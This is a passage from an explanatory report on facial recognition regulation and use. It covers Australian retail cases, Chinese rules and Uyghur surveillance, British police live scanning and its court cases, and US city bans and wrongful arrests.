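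Bunnings appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal and on 4 February 2026 won on the most important point, whether it could collect customers' biometric data without their consent. Australian law normally requires consent but has exceptions. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* explains that Bunnings could use them because it had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft in its stores. According to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the tribunal still agreed with the commissioner that Bunnings had not given customers proper notice, and said the company should have carried out a formal, written risk assessment.

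Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026), in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*, noted a few days later that the regulator had not ruled out an appeal of its own. The regulator has since updated its advice for shops to follow the tribunal's decision, which it interprets as confirming a "high bar" for the technology (OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*).

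The discount chain Kmart had a weaker reason for scanning faces. Between 2020 and 2022 it used facial recognition in 28 stores to detect refund fraud, scanning everyone who came in and everyone at the returns counter. In September 2025 the commissioner ruled that Kmart had broken the law. The tribunal later took a different approach in its Bunnings ruling, but Kmart would probably find it hard to benefit from that approach, because refund fraud doesn't injure anyone and a shop can fight it by asking for a receipt.

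The tribunal's exception is reasonable for a store where staff face real violence. Its weakness is that the store can scan every customer without consent if a few are dangerous enough. Someone who objects can only shop elsewhere, and even then can't avoid being scanned if the other hardware shop in town has installed the same cameras.

### A law lecturer at a wildlife park

Chinese law gives more weight to alternatives to face recognition. The country's most famous face recognition case began in 2019, when Guo Bing, who taught law at a university in Hangzhou, bought an annual pass to a local wildlife park for 1,360 yuan (about $200). Passholders entered by scanning a fingerprint. A few months later, the park replaced the fingerprint scanners with facial recognition and told Guo he could not get in unless he registered his face, so he sued.

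In November 2020 a Hangzhou court ordered the park to pay Guo 1,038 yuan and delete his facial data. In April 2021 an appeal court ordered it to delete his fingerprint data too. The victory was narrow, because Guo won largely on the grounds that the park had changed the terms of a contract, and the courts refused his request to declare its rules on biometric entry invalid. The park had been using either verification or a small gallery of its own customers, and was not trying to identify strangers. Still, the case showed that a Chinese company could lose in court for requiring face recognition when a ticket would be enough.

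China's personal information law, which gives faceprints extra protection, followed in November 2021. More detailed rules, the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), took effect on 1 June 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with the ministry that runs the police, and they would have helped Guo directly.

An organisation that relies on consent must make sure it is explicit and freely given, and people can withdraw it later. The organisation cannot make a face scan the only option if another method would serve the same purpose, as datenschutz notizen's *China's face recognition regulation* explains. A block of flats could offer residents a key card, for example. Cameras with facial recognition are allowed in public places only where necessary for public security, and they must have clear signs. They are banned in private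 areas such as hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets.

In China, any organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities within 30 working days. It must also submit an assessment of the effect on people's privacy, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing's digital rule* reports that 69 organisations in Beijing had begun the process. Registration is a good idea in principle, because a regulator cannot inspect a database it doesn't know about, but in China it also lets the government know where to find more faces.

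The measures have a large exemption for developers. They do not apply to research or algorithm training, according to Hunton's *China releases new rules regarding the use of facial recognition technology*.

### The police are a different matter

The "public security" condition restricts a wildlife park, but ordinary police work meets it. Under the 2021 law, state bodies do not need consent for work within their legal duties, and do not have to notify people if doing so would interfere with that work. The strictest parts of the Chinese rules therefore protect people from companies, landlords and hotels.

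Rules about consent for faceprints give little protection against software that sorts faces by apparent ethnicity, because it does not need a gallery of known faces or a name. Police in China have used such software on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the north-western region of Xinjiang. In April 2019 *The New York Times* reported that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had used software 500,000 times in a single month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. One supplier, CloudWalk, advertised a system that would alert the police if a neighbourhood with one Uyghur resident suddenly had six. The products in the *Gender Shades* study sorted faces by sex in much the same way.

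In February 2019 a Dutch security researcher, Victor Gevers, found an unprotected database belonging to SenseNets, a Chinese facial recognition company. It held the names, identity card numbers and recent locations of more than 2.5 million people, many of them in Xinjiang. In 24 hours the system had recorded about 6.7 million locations, with labels such as "mosque" and "hotel".

The same year, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang and found that it drew on cameras, checkpoints and many other records to flag people for investigation. A person could be flagged for using too much electricity. Police sent some of those flagged to detention camps. Facial recognition was one of many sources of information, so the camps can't be blamed on it, but it helped officers keep track of people who had committed no crime.

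The Chinese government describes its policies in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism. The United Nations human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims there may amount to crimes against humanity. Uyghurs who object to a face scan at a hotel can now ask to check in another way, but they have no alternative at a police checkpoint.

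## Live face recognition by British police

British police also scan people in the street without their consent. Unlike the authorities in Moscow, they put up signs and publish figures on false alerts, so outsiders can check some of their claims. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, first tested live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it in ordinary policing since 2020, according to SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. *Police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, lists other users from North Wales to Norfolk and reports that the government promised ten vans to seven forces. Immigration officers now have rules for using it too, as McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*.

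### A deployment from start to finish

According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of a ruling on the Metropolitan Police's policy, officers may scan faces in a place only if it is a hotspot for crime or missing people, if they are protecting a major event or important infrastructure, or if they have intelligence that someone they are looking for is likely to be there. Senior officers must authorise the operation and consider whether it is proportionate, including whether it might discourage a lawful protest.

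Officers then build the watchlist, which can include suspects, people wanted by the courts, people under court-imposed conditions and missing people. The Met's lists often contain more than 10,000 names, and many of the pictures come from earlier arrests.

The Metropolitan Police never sets the match threshold below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. A score of 0.64 does not mean that the software is 64% sure of a match.

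Cameras on a marked van, or on lampposts in newer deployments, film people as they walk past. The software scores how closely each face matches those on the watchlist. If no score reaches the threshold, the system blurs the person's face in the images and immediately deletes the faceprint. If a score reaches it, officers nearby get an alert, compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person. If they stop someone, they are supposed to check who the person is before doing anything else.

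Deleting every unmatched faceprint is the main protection against mass tracking. Once the faceprints are deleted, police cannot use the system to find out next month who walked through Croydon today. In Moscow, by contrast, $200 bought a month of Anna Kuznetsova's movements from the city's camera network. But the cameras do not require deletion. It is a policy and a software setting, and a future government could change both.

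In addition to scanning faces live, Met officers can photograph someone they have stopped and search for that person's face, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, and detectives run retrospective searches.

### How often the alerts are right

The Metropolitan Police's latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. In that time the force scanned about 3.1 million faces and got 2,077 alerts, of which it counted 10 (about 0.5%) as false. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the operations led to 962 arrests, about 46 for every 100 alerts, and more than a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls.

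Figures for the calendar year 2025 are similar. SE Londoner reported over 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests, and the Met counted 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* gives a higher total of 4.2 million scanned, which would make the false alert rate slightly lower. All these face totals count scans, so a commuter who passes the same van ten times adds ten.

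Smaller operations have had mixed results. The Met's trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. A trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and also produced one false match, but it cost £320,000 and did not directly lead to any arrests (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

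| Deployments | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Faces per false alert | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3.1 million | 10 | 962 | 310,000 | 3,200 |
| Met, calendar year 2025 | 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 | 290,000 | 3,500 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 | 470,000 | 2,700 |
| Rail trial | 500,000 | 1 | 0 | 500,000 | no arrests |

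These error rates are very low, and critics who call the cameras wildly inaccurate are out of date. In 2019, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex studied six of the Met's early trials and could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct.

The rail trial shows that accurate software does not guarantee arrests. At Croydon's rate, scanning 500,000 faces would have led to more than 180 arrests. The difference presumably comes from the watchlist or the choice of stations, since the false match rates were about the same.

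Sussex Police went further and called its system "100 percent" accurate, because all of its 61 alerts had correctly identified someone on the watchlist (Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*). The force had scanned 180,000 faces, which would produce about 0.6 false alerts at the Met's error rate, so having none is unremarkable. The figure also leaves out wanted people who walked past the cameras without setting off an alert, and no force can count them.

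### Ed Bridges and South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, a campaigner in Cardiff, brought the first legal challenge to police use of the technology. South Wales Police had put cameras on a shopping street there shortly before Christmas 2017 and, in March 2018, outside an arms fair where Bridges was protesting. He complained that the police had processed his face at all, though he was not on either watchlist and was not falsely matched.

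He lost in the High Court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled partly in his favour. As in the *Glukhin* case against Russia, interference with private life had to be "in accordance with the law". The judges found that South Wales Police's rules left individual officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. One permitted watchlist category, people about whom the police wanted intelligence, could have covered almost anyone.

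The force had also failed to examine bias properly. The Equality Act requires public bodies to consider how their work may affect people of different races and sexes. South Wales Police had never checked whether its software made more mistakes with some groups than with others, and the supplier kept the details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges held that the police had a duty to find out whether the software was biased, and could not use the supplier's secrecy as an excuse. They did not find that the software was biased. They also found the force's data protection assessment inadequate.

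Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought that the effect on him was negligible, and that multiplying it by everyone else who had walked past could not make it serious. That is reasonable if the harm is a scan that lasts less than a second, but less convincing if the harm is to society, because scanning every crowd might discourage protest even though a single scan does not.

The ruling did not ban the technology, and South Wales Police later resumed using it under new rules. Parliament did not pass a specific law. In February 2026 Liberty, the rights group that acted as Bridges's solicitors, complained in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* that more than five years had passed since the judgment.

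### Shaun Thompson and the Met

On 23 February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. The software had matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Big Brother Watch says they held him for more than 20 minutes and checked him for scars and tattoos, although he had shown them several identity documents.

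Face recognition software can be expected to confuse brothers who look alike. The failure of the human check is more worrying, because the officers should have been able to resolve the mistake in a minute or two. Once the software had identified Thompson as a wanted man, they apparently gave the match more weight than his documents. The Met later paid him a settlement.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a case against the Met in May 2024. Before it reached a hearing, the case led the force to review its policy and replace it that September. The new policy removed some broad categories from the force's watchlists, including victims and associates of people already listed.

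The case was therefore about the new policy. Thompson and Carlo argued that it still let officers scan people in most of London, because almost any busy area could count as a crime hotspot. On 21 April 2026 the High Court rejected this argument. Two judges held that the three permitted uses, the criteria for watchlists and the need for senior approval together left no room for arbitrary decisions. They distinguished the policy from the one in *Bridges*. They also said the police identify hotspots from crime data, intelligence and the force's experience, not from the number of passers-by.

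That was a decisive win for the Met, but only on whether its rules were clear, and clear rules can still allow too much. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate or that the Met had failed in its equality duty, so the judges ruled on neither point. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) stresses how much this left unanswered. The judges also refused to consider expert reports on how much of London the policy covers and how well the cameras work, because neither issue was relevant to whether the rules were clear. In *Glukhin*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia on necessity, the question a future British challenger would have most reason to raise.

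Big Brother Watch said it supported Thompson in seeking to appeal. The judges considered Carlo an advocate and gave no weight to large parts of her statements.

### The laboratory tests

After *Bridges*, the Met and South Wales Police asked the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test their software. In the trials described in its 2023 report, about 400 volunteers walked past the cameras among the public. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. With 10,000 people on the list, it wrongly flagged about 1 passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at 0.6, but at lower thresholds the software made more false matches with Black people.

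The Met cites this test as evidence that its system is balanced, and based its minimum threshold of 0.6 on the results. But a strict threshold produces few false matches, so a test of that size can't show much about who is falsely matched.

Results from street use give some cause for concern. Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's annual report involved Black people. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the force's reply that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was "not statistically significant".

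That reply is hard to accept without more data. About 13.5% of Londoners are Black, so if false alerts fell on Londoners at random, the chance of eight or more out of ten involving Black people would be about 1 in 260,000. The people who pass the cameras are not a cross-section of London, but even if half of them were Black, the chance would be only about 1 in 18.

The software may still not be the cause, since a watchlist that over-represents Black people would also raise their share of false alerts. The Met could test this by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and, if possible, an estimate of the ethnic make-up of the people it scans. SE Londoner's separate finding that the cameras disproportionately flag Black Londoners includes correct alerts, so it raises questions about whom the police put on watchlists and where they park the vans.

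### The retrospective system

The evidence of bias is much stronger for retrospective searches. Police forces can search the Police National Database, which holds millions of custody photographs, including some of people who were never convicted. In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, released the laboratory's tests of the software used for these searches. The tests measured how often a search for someone who was not in the gallery returned a false match. At one of the lower settings, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women it was 9.9%, almost 250 times the rate for white people.

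A higher threshold greatly reduced the difference. *The Guardian* reported that month that police leaders had ordered the increase in 2024 after learning of the problem, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

The forces had reason to complain, since some of the lost leads would have been genuine. But they kept a setting they knew was far more likely to implicate innocent Black and Asian people. The episode shows that even when laboratory testing for bias identifies a fair setting, the police can choose another unless a rule makes them use it.

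The Home Office says that a replacement, available to forces from 2027, is highly accurate and without bias. "Without bias" is too strong a claim for any algorithm unless the threshold and gallery are specified, because both affect the result.

### Did the Croydon cameras cut crime?

The government's best evidence that live facial recognition prevents crime comes from Croydon, where the Met mounted cameras on lampposts and other existing structures. The cameras operated from October 2025 to March 2026 and led to 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Met reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The Home Office repeated all three figures in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

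The arrests are the most solid of the three. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports an arrest every 35 minutes of operation, including 37 for breaching court-imposed conditions. Some of the people arrested would have been caught anyway, though probably later and at greater expense.

A before-and-after comparison can show that crime fell, but not that the cameras caused it to fall. To estimate their effect, the Met would need to compare Croydon with a similar area that had no cameras:

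effect = (change in Croydon) − (change in the comparison area)

If crime in the other area had fallen by 8%, the cameras could account for at most about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's 10.5% fall. If it had risen by 3%, their effect would look larger than the Met's figure. The published figures include no comparison area, although crime was also changing elsewhere in London, where the murder rate had reached a record low.

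The Met's choice of Croydon makes the comparison harder to interpret. According to Biometric Update, the force chose it partly because crime there was high. Places picked after an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year even if nobody does anything, an effect called regression to the mean. Facial recognition vans had also operated in Croydon before, so the comparison was between more scanning and less, which could understate any real effect.

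The short operating hours are another reason for doubt. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests would take about 101 hours, or roughly four hours a week. The cameras would also have to affect crime during the other 164 hours of the week. They might if the people arrested were prolific offenders, and the police say that more than 60% had committed their offences in Croydon. But other police work in the borough is an equally plausible explanation. The figure for violence against women and girls needs extra caution because it covers fewer offences, so it will vary more from year to year. It also depends on whether victims report the offences.

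The New Zealand supermarket trial, which used comparison stores, produced better evidence about crime than London's police have. The Met could run a better test at little cost. Since the cameras only operate for a few hours at a time, it could pick several suitable areas and choose at random which get them first. Instead, it announced in June 2026 that it would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year (SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026)).

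### Checking on registered sex offenders

The Met's watchlists include registered sex offenders as well as people it wants to arrest. It uses its cameras to check on the offenders, who must keep the police informed of details such as their address. Some are also under court orders that restrict where they go or whom they meet.

At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used live face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching orders or notification rules. The other 79, or 92%, were presumably free to go.

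There is a good case for these checks, because the cameras can catch breaches that officers would otherwise discover only by chance, and a convicted offender under legal restrictions has less reason to expect anonymity than a passer-by. The Home Office said in December 2025 that the Met had found more than 100 registered sex offenders breaching their conditions in two years.

Most of those stopped at the carnival had done nothing wrong that day. The police knew they were convicted offenders but did not know of any breach, and used the stops to look for one. The police can easily extend the technology from finding wanted people to supervising sex offenders who are not wanted, partly because few people will object on their behalf. The same method would work for anyone on bail or probation. Parliament should decide whether those groups should expect a check whenever they go to a street festival,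 and the police should not make that decision themselves by adding a category to a watchlist.

### The plans of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced that it would create a specific law for facial recognition, admitting that the existing requirements were spread across a "vast patchwork system". Its *Options assessment* had listed the overseers, including the Information Commissioner, the police inspectorate, the College of Policing and the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras. In August, Muncaster (2026) had reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* that the Information Commissioner's Office was still calling on forces to follow its recommendations.

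The announcement has five main parts:

- A statutory framework would require police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence, so that officers use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area.
- A single watchdog would monitor police use and, in extreme cases, could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology.
- Someone independent would have to test any technology for bias by age, gender and race before the police could use it.
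- A code of practice would set binding standards for every force.
- A separate code would cover shops and other businesses that use facial recognition against crime.

The framework would also apply to other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). The framework would be the main restriction on live scanning in Britain, because the European Union's limits do not apply there.

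The condition about wanted people may restrict the police very little, because with more than 10,000 people on a watchlist, some of them could be in almost any busy part of London. A rule that required officers to have a reason to expect particular people, or people wanted for serious offences, would be stricter. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she would not expect the police to use the technology over an unpaid parking fine (TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*). That case is easy to decide, but the law will need to deal with shoplifting, missed court dates and the sex offenders at the carnival, most of whom were not wanted.

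The watchdog is a more promising idea. British police, unlike Clearview, will obey a court order, so the power to seek an injunction could be effective even if the watchdog rarely used it. But that power helps only after somebody has found a problem. PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026), from a group of academics, proposed sorting uses by risk and requiring the riskiest to have an independent regulator's approval in advance and to use technology that had already been certified. Advance approval would slow the police down and might be excessive for each van deployment, but it seems about right for a new category of watchlist or a permanent set of cameras.

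Mandatory bias testing is also worthwhile, but the law should require forces to keep using the threshold that passed the test. Otherwise they could repeat the reversal over the Police National Database.

### What the public and the commissioner said

The consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The government received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, and did not treat them as representative of the public, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). That was sensible, because people who answer government consultations tend to have strong opinions or work in the field.

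In a separate Home Office survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, designed to be representative, two in three supported police use of facial recognition. The Home Office reported that 97% considered retrospective searches at least sometimes acceptable, and 88% said the same of live ones. The two-thirds figure is more informative, because someone who would allow live scanning only to find a terrorist or a missing child still counts among the 88%. Respondents also worried about misuse, false identification and privacy, so the survey supports the government's decision to legislate at least as much as its decision to buy more vans.

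William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had called the consultation a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" in his submission, *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026). On 17 November he welcomed the plans but said they did not explain how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would judge each new technology, how the business code would be enforced, or whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. The *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) adds that he had seen forces run live deployments differently, which is a good argument for a national code. He also expects the software to spread to existing camera networks, officers' body cameras and drones, and a law written for vans with signs beside them would be poorly suited to drones.

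Campaigners object mainly that the government funded more police use before its consultation was over. Carlo said that a government which took the consultation seriously would have stopped police use until it ended, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Her group wants the technology limited to the most serious cases and argues that routine scanning turns a walk through town into an identity check. That comparison is partly right, because the cameras do check every face. But so far nearly all the scans are deleted immediately, unlike what an officer learns by demanding everyone's papers. The group's point about timing is stronger, because Parliament will find it harder to impose strict limits once the police have bought cameras and arranged their work around them.

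After the April ruling, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, urged Parliament not to "over-regulate" technology that helps to catch criminals. The November announcement followed an £11 million investment to triple the number of vans available in England and Wales.

The government intends to put the framework into its Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced when Webster made his statement. On 25 November the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026). The committee will examine whether tools such as live facial recognition deliver the benefits that police forces expect.

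## Police and immigration agents in the United States

The United States has no national law on police use of facial recognition, so cities were the first to restrict it. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own police and other departments from using the technology, after its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 for the ban.

### City bans and borrowed searches

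San Francisco's ordinance covers live and retrospective searches, and forbids departments to use the results of anyone else's search. It does not apply to businesses, private individuals or federal agencies, so shops could keep their watchlists and border officers could keep scanning travellers at the airport.

Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California soon followed, and Boston and Minneapolis later passed bans, according to Mills (2026) in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 by also banning private use in public spaces. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Yu and Wessler count more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions that have banned police use.

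Some places later relaxed their bans. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020, but in 2022, when murders were rising, it began allowing searches for suspects in violent crimes. Virginia almost completely banned local police from using the technology in 2021 and replaced the ban with a set of rules a year later.

Police elsewhere got round the bans by asking colleagues in other towns to run searches for them. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had done this at least five times, without getting a match. Officers in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches, most of them from a smaller department nearby. A San Francisco police spokesman admitted that the requests broke the ordinance, but the city did not penalise the department. A ban like this needs an audit of officers' requests to other agencies, because those searches won't appear on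 their own department's systems.

A city also has no power over federal agents. Minneapolis has banned its police from using facial recognition since 2021, yet early in 2026 immigration agents were scanning people's faces there with a phone app.

### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

The best-known wrongful arrest followed a theft in October 2018, when a man took five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Police missed several chances to discover that Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb, was not the thief.

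The picture came from a security camera in a dimly lit shop, and the thief wore a baseball cap and did not look at the lens. Robertson, in *Detroit man sues police for wrongfully arresting him based on facial recognition*, blamed the false accusation partly on this "bad source photo". An examiner could have refused to search with it, but no rule required them to.

The Michigan State Police compared the picture with a gallery of about 49 million photographs, including driving licence photos. The software returned a ranked list of candidates. According to Williams's lawyers, an old licence photo of him came ninth, and his current one, which was also in the gallery, did not appear at all. That should have made the examiner doubtful, but the examiner sent Williams's name to Detroit as a lead, in a report that warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or grounds for an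 arrest.

A detective then put the old licence photo in a line-up with pictures of five other men and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the recording. She chose Williams. She was repeating the software's comparison, using the same bad footage, but the police treated her choice as independent confirmation and obtained a warrant.

In January 2020 officers arrested Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the picture of the thief next to his own face, and a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Williams had a partial alibi, a video he had posted from his car on the way home from work at about the time of the theft. The police had not asked him before the arrest where he was that evening.

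### Why the line-up doesn't help

The ACLU of Minnesota explains that a photo from a facial recognition search will probably look more like the suspect than the "filler" photos around it, so a witness is more likely to choose it by mistake. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit out of a line-up 70% of the time. If police found an innocent suspect through a phone number, he would look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and the witness might pick him 10% of the time. The witness would then be seven times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. But if software chose the innocent man out of millions because he resembled the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. The witness would then be only 1.4 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect, so the line-up would give police almost no evidence of guilt.

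These percentages are made up, but the problem is real. A police officer who compares the two pictures will see a resemblance, as a witness would, because the software chose the picture of the suspect for that resemblance. Useful corroboration has to come from something other than the face, such as a phone's location, a fingerprint or a bank record.

James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if used on its own. His figure was not based on a test, but it was a good description of how unreliable a lead is before anyone investigates it.

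### The rules Detroit accepted

Williams sued in 2021, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change how its police work. The settlement has these main rules:

- Police may not arrest someone solely on the result of a facial recognition search, or on a line-up that directly follows one.
- They may not put someone in a line-up because of a search unless they also have independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.
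- Officers must have training on the technology's risks, including its higher rate of false matches for people of colour.
- The department must review every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant.

The second rule is the most valuable because it stops the police from showing a witness a lookalike whom they have no other reason to suspect. It would have protected Williams. But a crime may go unsolved if the only evidence is a blurred picture and one honest witness.

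Yu and Wessler list three wrongful arrests in Detroit, the latest in February 2023, and none since the settlement. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because such cases are rare and can take years to become known. A federal court can enforce the settlement for only four years, so the city could relax its rules in 2028.

### The known wrongful arrests

By April 2026, the ACLU knew of 14 people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a false match, and by June it knew of 15. The number of publicly known cases is now at least 16, because none of the ACLU's 15 was in Kentucky, where Alain Vizcay Osorio's case reached a federal court in November.

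There are certainly more such cases, because people who never learn about a facial recognition search cannot complain about it. Oklahoma police arrested Kimberlee Williams (no relation to Robert) in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. According to the ACLU of Maryland, the detective who wanted her for bank fraud told the court that someone had "identified" her, without mentioning facial recognition.

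Defenders of the technology can fairly answer that 16 is tiny compared with the 2 million searches police had run on Clearview alone by 2024. But American police do not publish figures on false alerts like the Metropolitan Police's, so nobody can calculate how often a search leads to the wrong person's arrest.

Brief, routine police checks would have prevented some of the known wrongful arrests, as would better software. Yu and Wessler report that in at least seven cases a witness chose the wrong person from a tainted line-up. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her over a carjacking by a woman who was not visibly pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for. Several others lived hundreds of miles from the crime.

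Most of the people arrested were Black, as expected given the higher false match rates for Black faces. More white people have appeared on the list recently, including Robert Dillon, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

### The cases of 2026

Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jails in two states and lost her job after a facial identification search linked her to a fraud in Maryland, where she had never been. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the fraudster to a national mailing list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran the search and replied with Williams's name. The police did not know who had run it or what software they had used. They compared the photographs themselves, thought the two women looked alike, and got a warrant. The ACLU has sent letters to three Maryland police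 departments demanding apologies and new rules, but has not sued them.

Dillon, a crab fisherman, sued after police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, accused him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. Facial recognition software had matched him to a grainy image, and an employee had picked him from a line-up. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) alleges that police withheld from the court that an employee had called the suspect a "regular" and that a search of number plate cameras had found no trace of Dillon's car in the area.

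Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, filed a $10 million claim in September against the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives. Facial recognition software had matched her to the photo on a fake identity card used by a bank thief. The photo on a fake card may not show the person carrying it, and according to the complaint, Lipps did not resemble the woman on the bank's cameras. Bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee. Lipps spent about six months in custody, but the false match may not account for all of that time. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that part of it was spent resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated case.

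Osorio's lawsuit has produced the most important ruling so far. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, allegedly relied on a face recognition match alone to accuse him of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. On 6 November Judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke a clearly established rule.

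Other judges do not have to follow a trial court's ruling, and a jury may still side with the detective. But officers who might have to defend themselves in court have a strong reason to check a match. The ruling does not decide whether a line-up built around a match counts as corroboration, which is the harder question in Dillon's case. Judges who understand how such line-ups work should rule that it does not.

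### Live alerts in New Orleans

American police mostly run retrospective searches. New Orleans is the main known exception, and its live system belonged to a private charity, Project NOLA. The charity, founded by a former police officer, runs thousands of security cameras in the city. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that about 200 of them compared passers-by with a watchlist and sent alerts to officers' phones.

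The alerts reportedly led to dozens of arrests and appear to conflict with the city's 2022 ordinance. AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems* summarises the ordinance as limiting facial recognition to investigating specific crimes after they happen. The ordinance also required the police to send images to trained examiners at a state centre and to report their searches to the city council. Officers skipped both steps when alerts came directly to them. The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the automatic alerts a month before the article appeared.

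Some of those arrested were probably dangerous, and a city with a serious murder problem had reason to want them caught. The objection is that in New Orleans a charity that voters could not remove chose whom to look for, whereas in London senior police officers are responsible for the watchlist. The New Orleans council had written rules for its police department without anticipating that somebody else would own the software. San Francisco's officers found a similar gap in their city's rules when they asked other towns for help.

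### A face scan in the street

Federal immigration agents use facial recognition with far fewer restrictions. Since 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers have had an app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government records and returns a possible name, with details such as nationality and immigration history. The software comes from NEC, one of the top performers in NIST's tests.

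The gallery consists largely of photographs that the government took for other purposes, such as processing border crossings and visa applications. 404 Media, which revealed the app in June 2025, reported that it could draw on about 200 million images. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes the app's use in Minnesota early in 2026, when thousands of agents took part in an operation that led to an estimated 4,000 arrests. It calls the technology "integral" to the operation but doesn't give the number of arrests that depended on it.

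ICE does not let people refuse a scan and keeps the data for 15 years, according to EPIC (2026), a campaign group. An internal government document obtained by 404 Media shows that this applies to American citizens too. ICE therefore keeps the scans of innocent citizens, whereas British police delete unmatched faceprints immediately.

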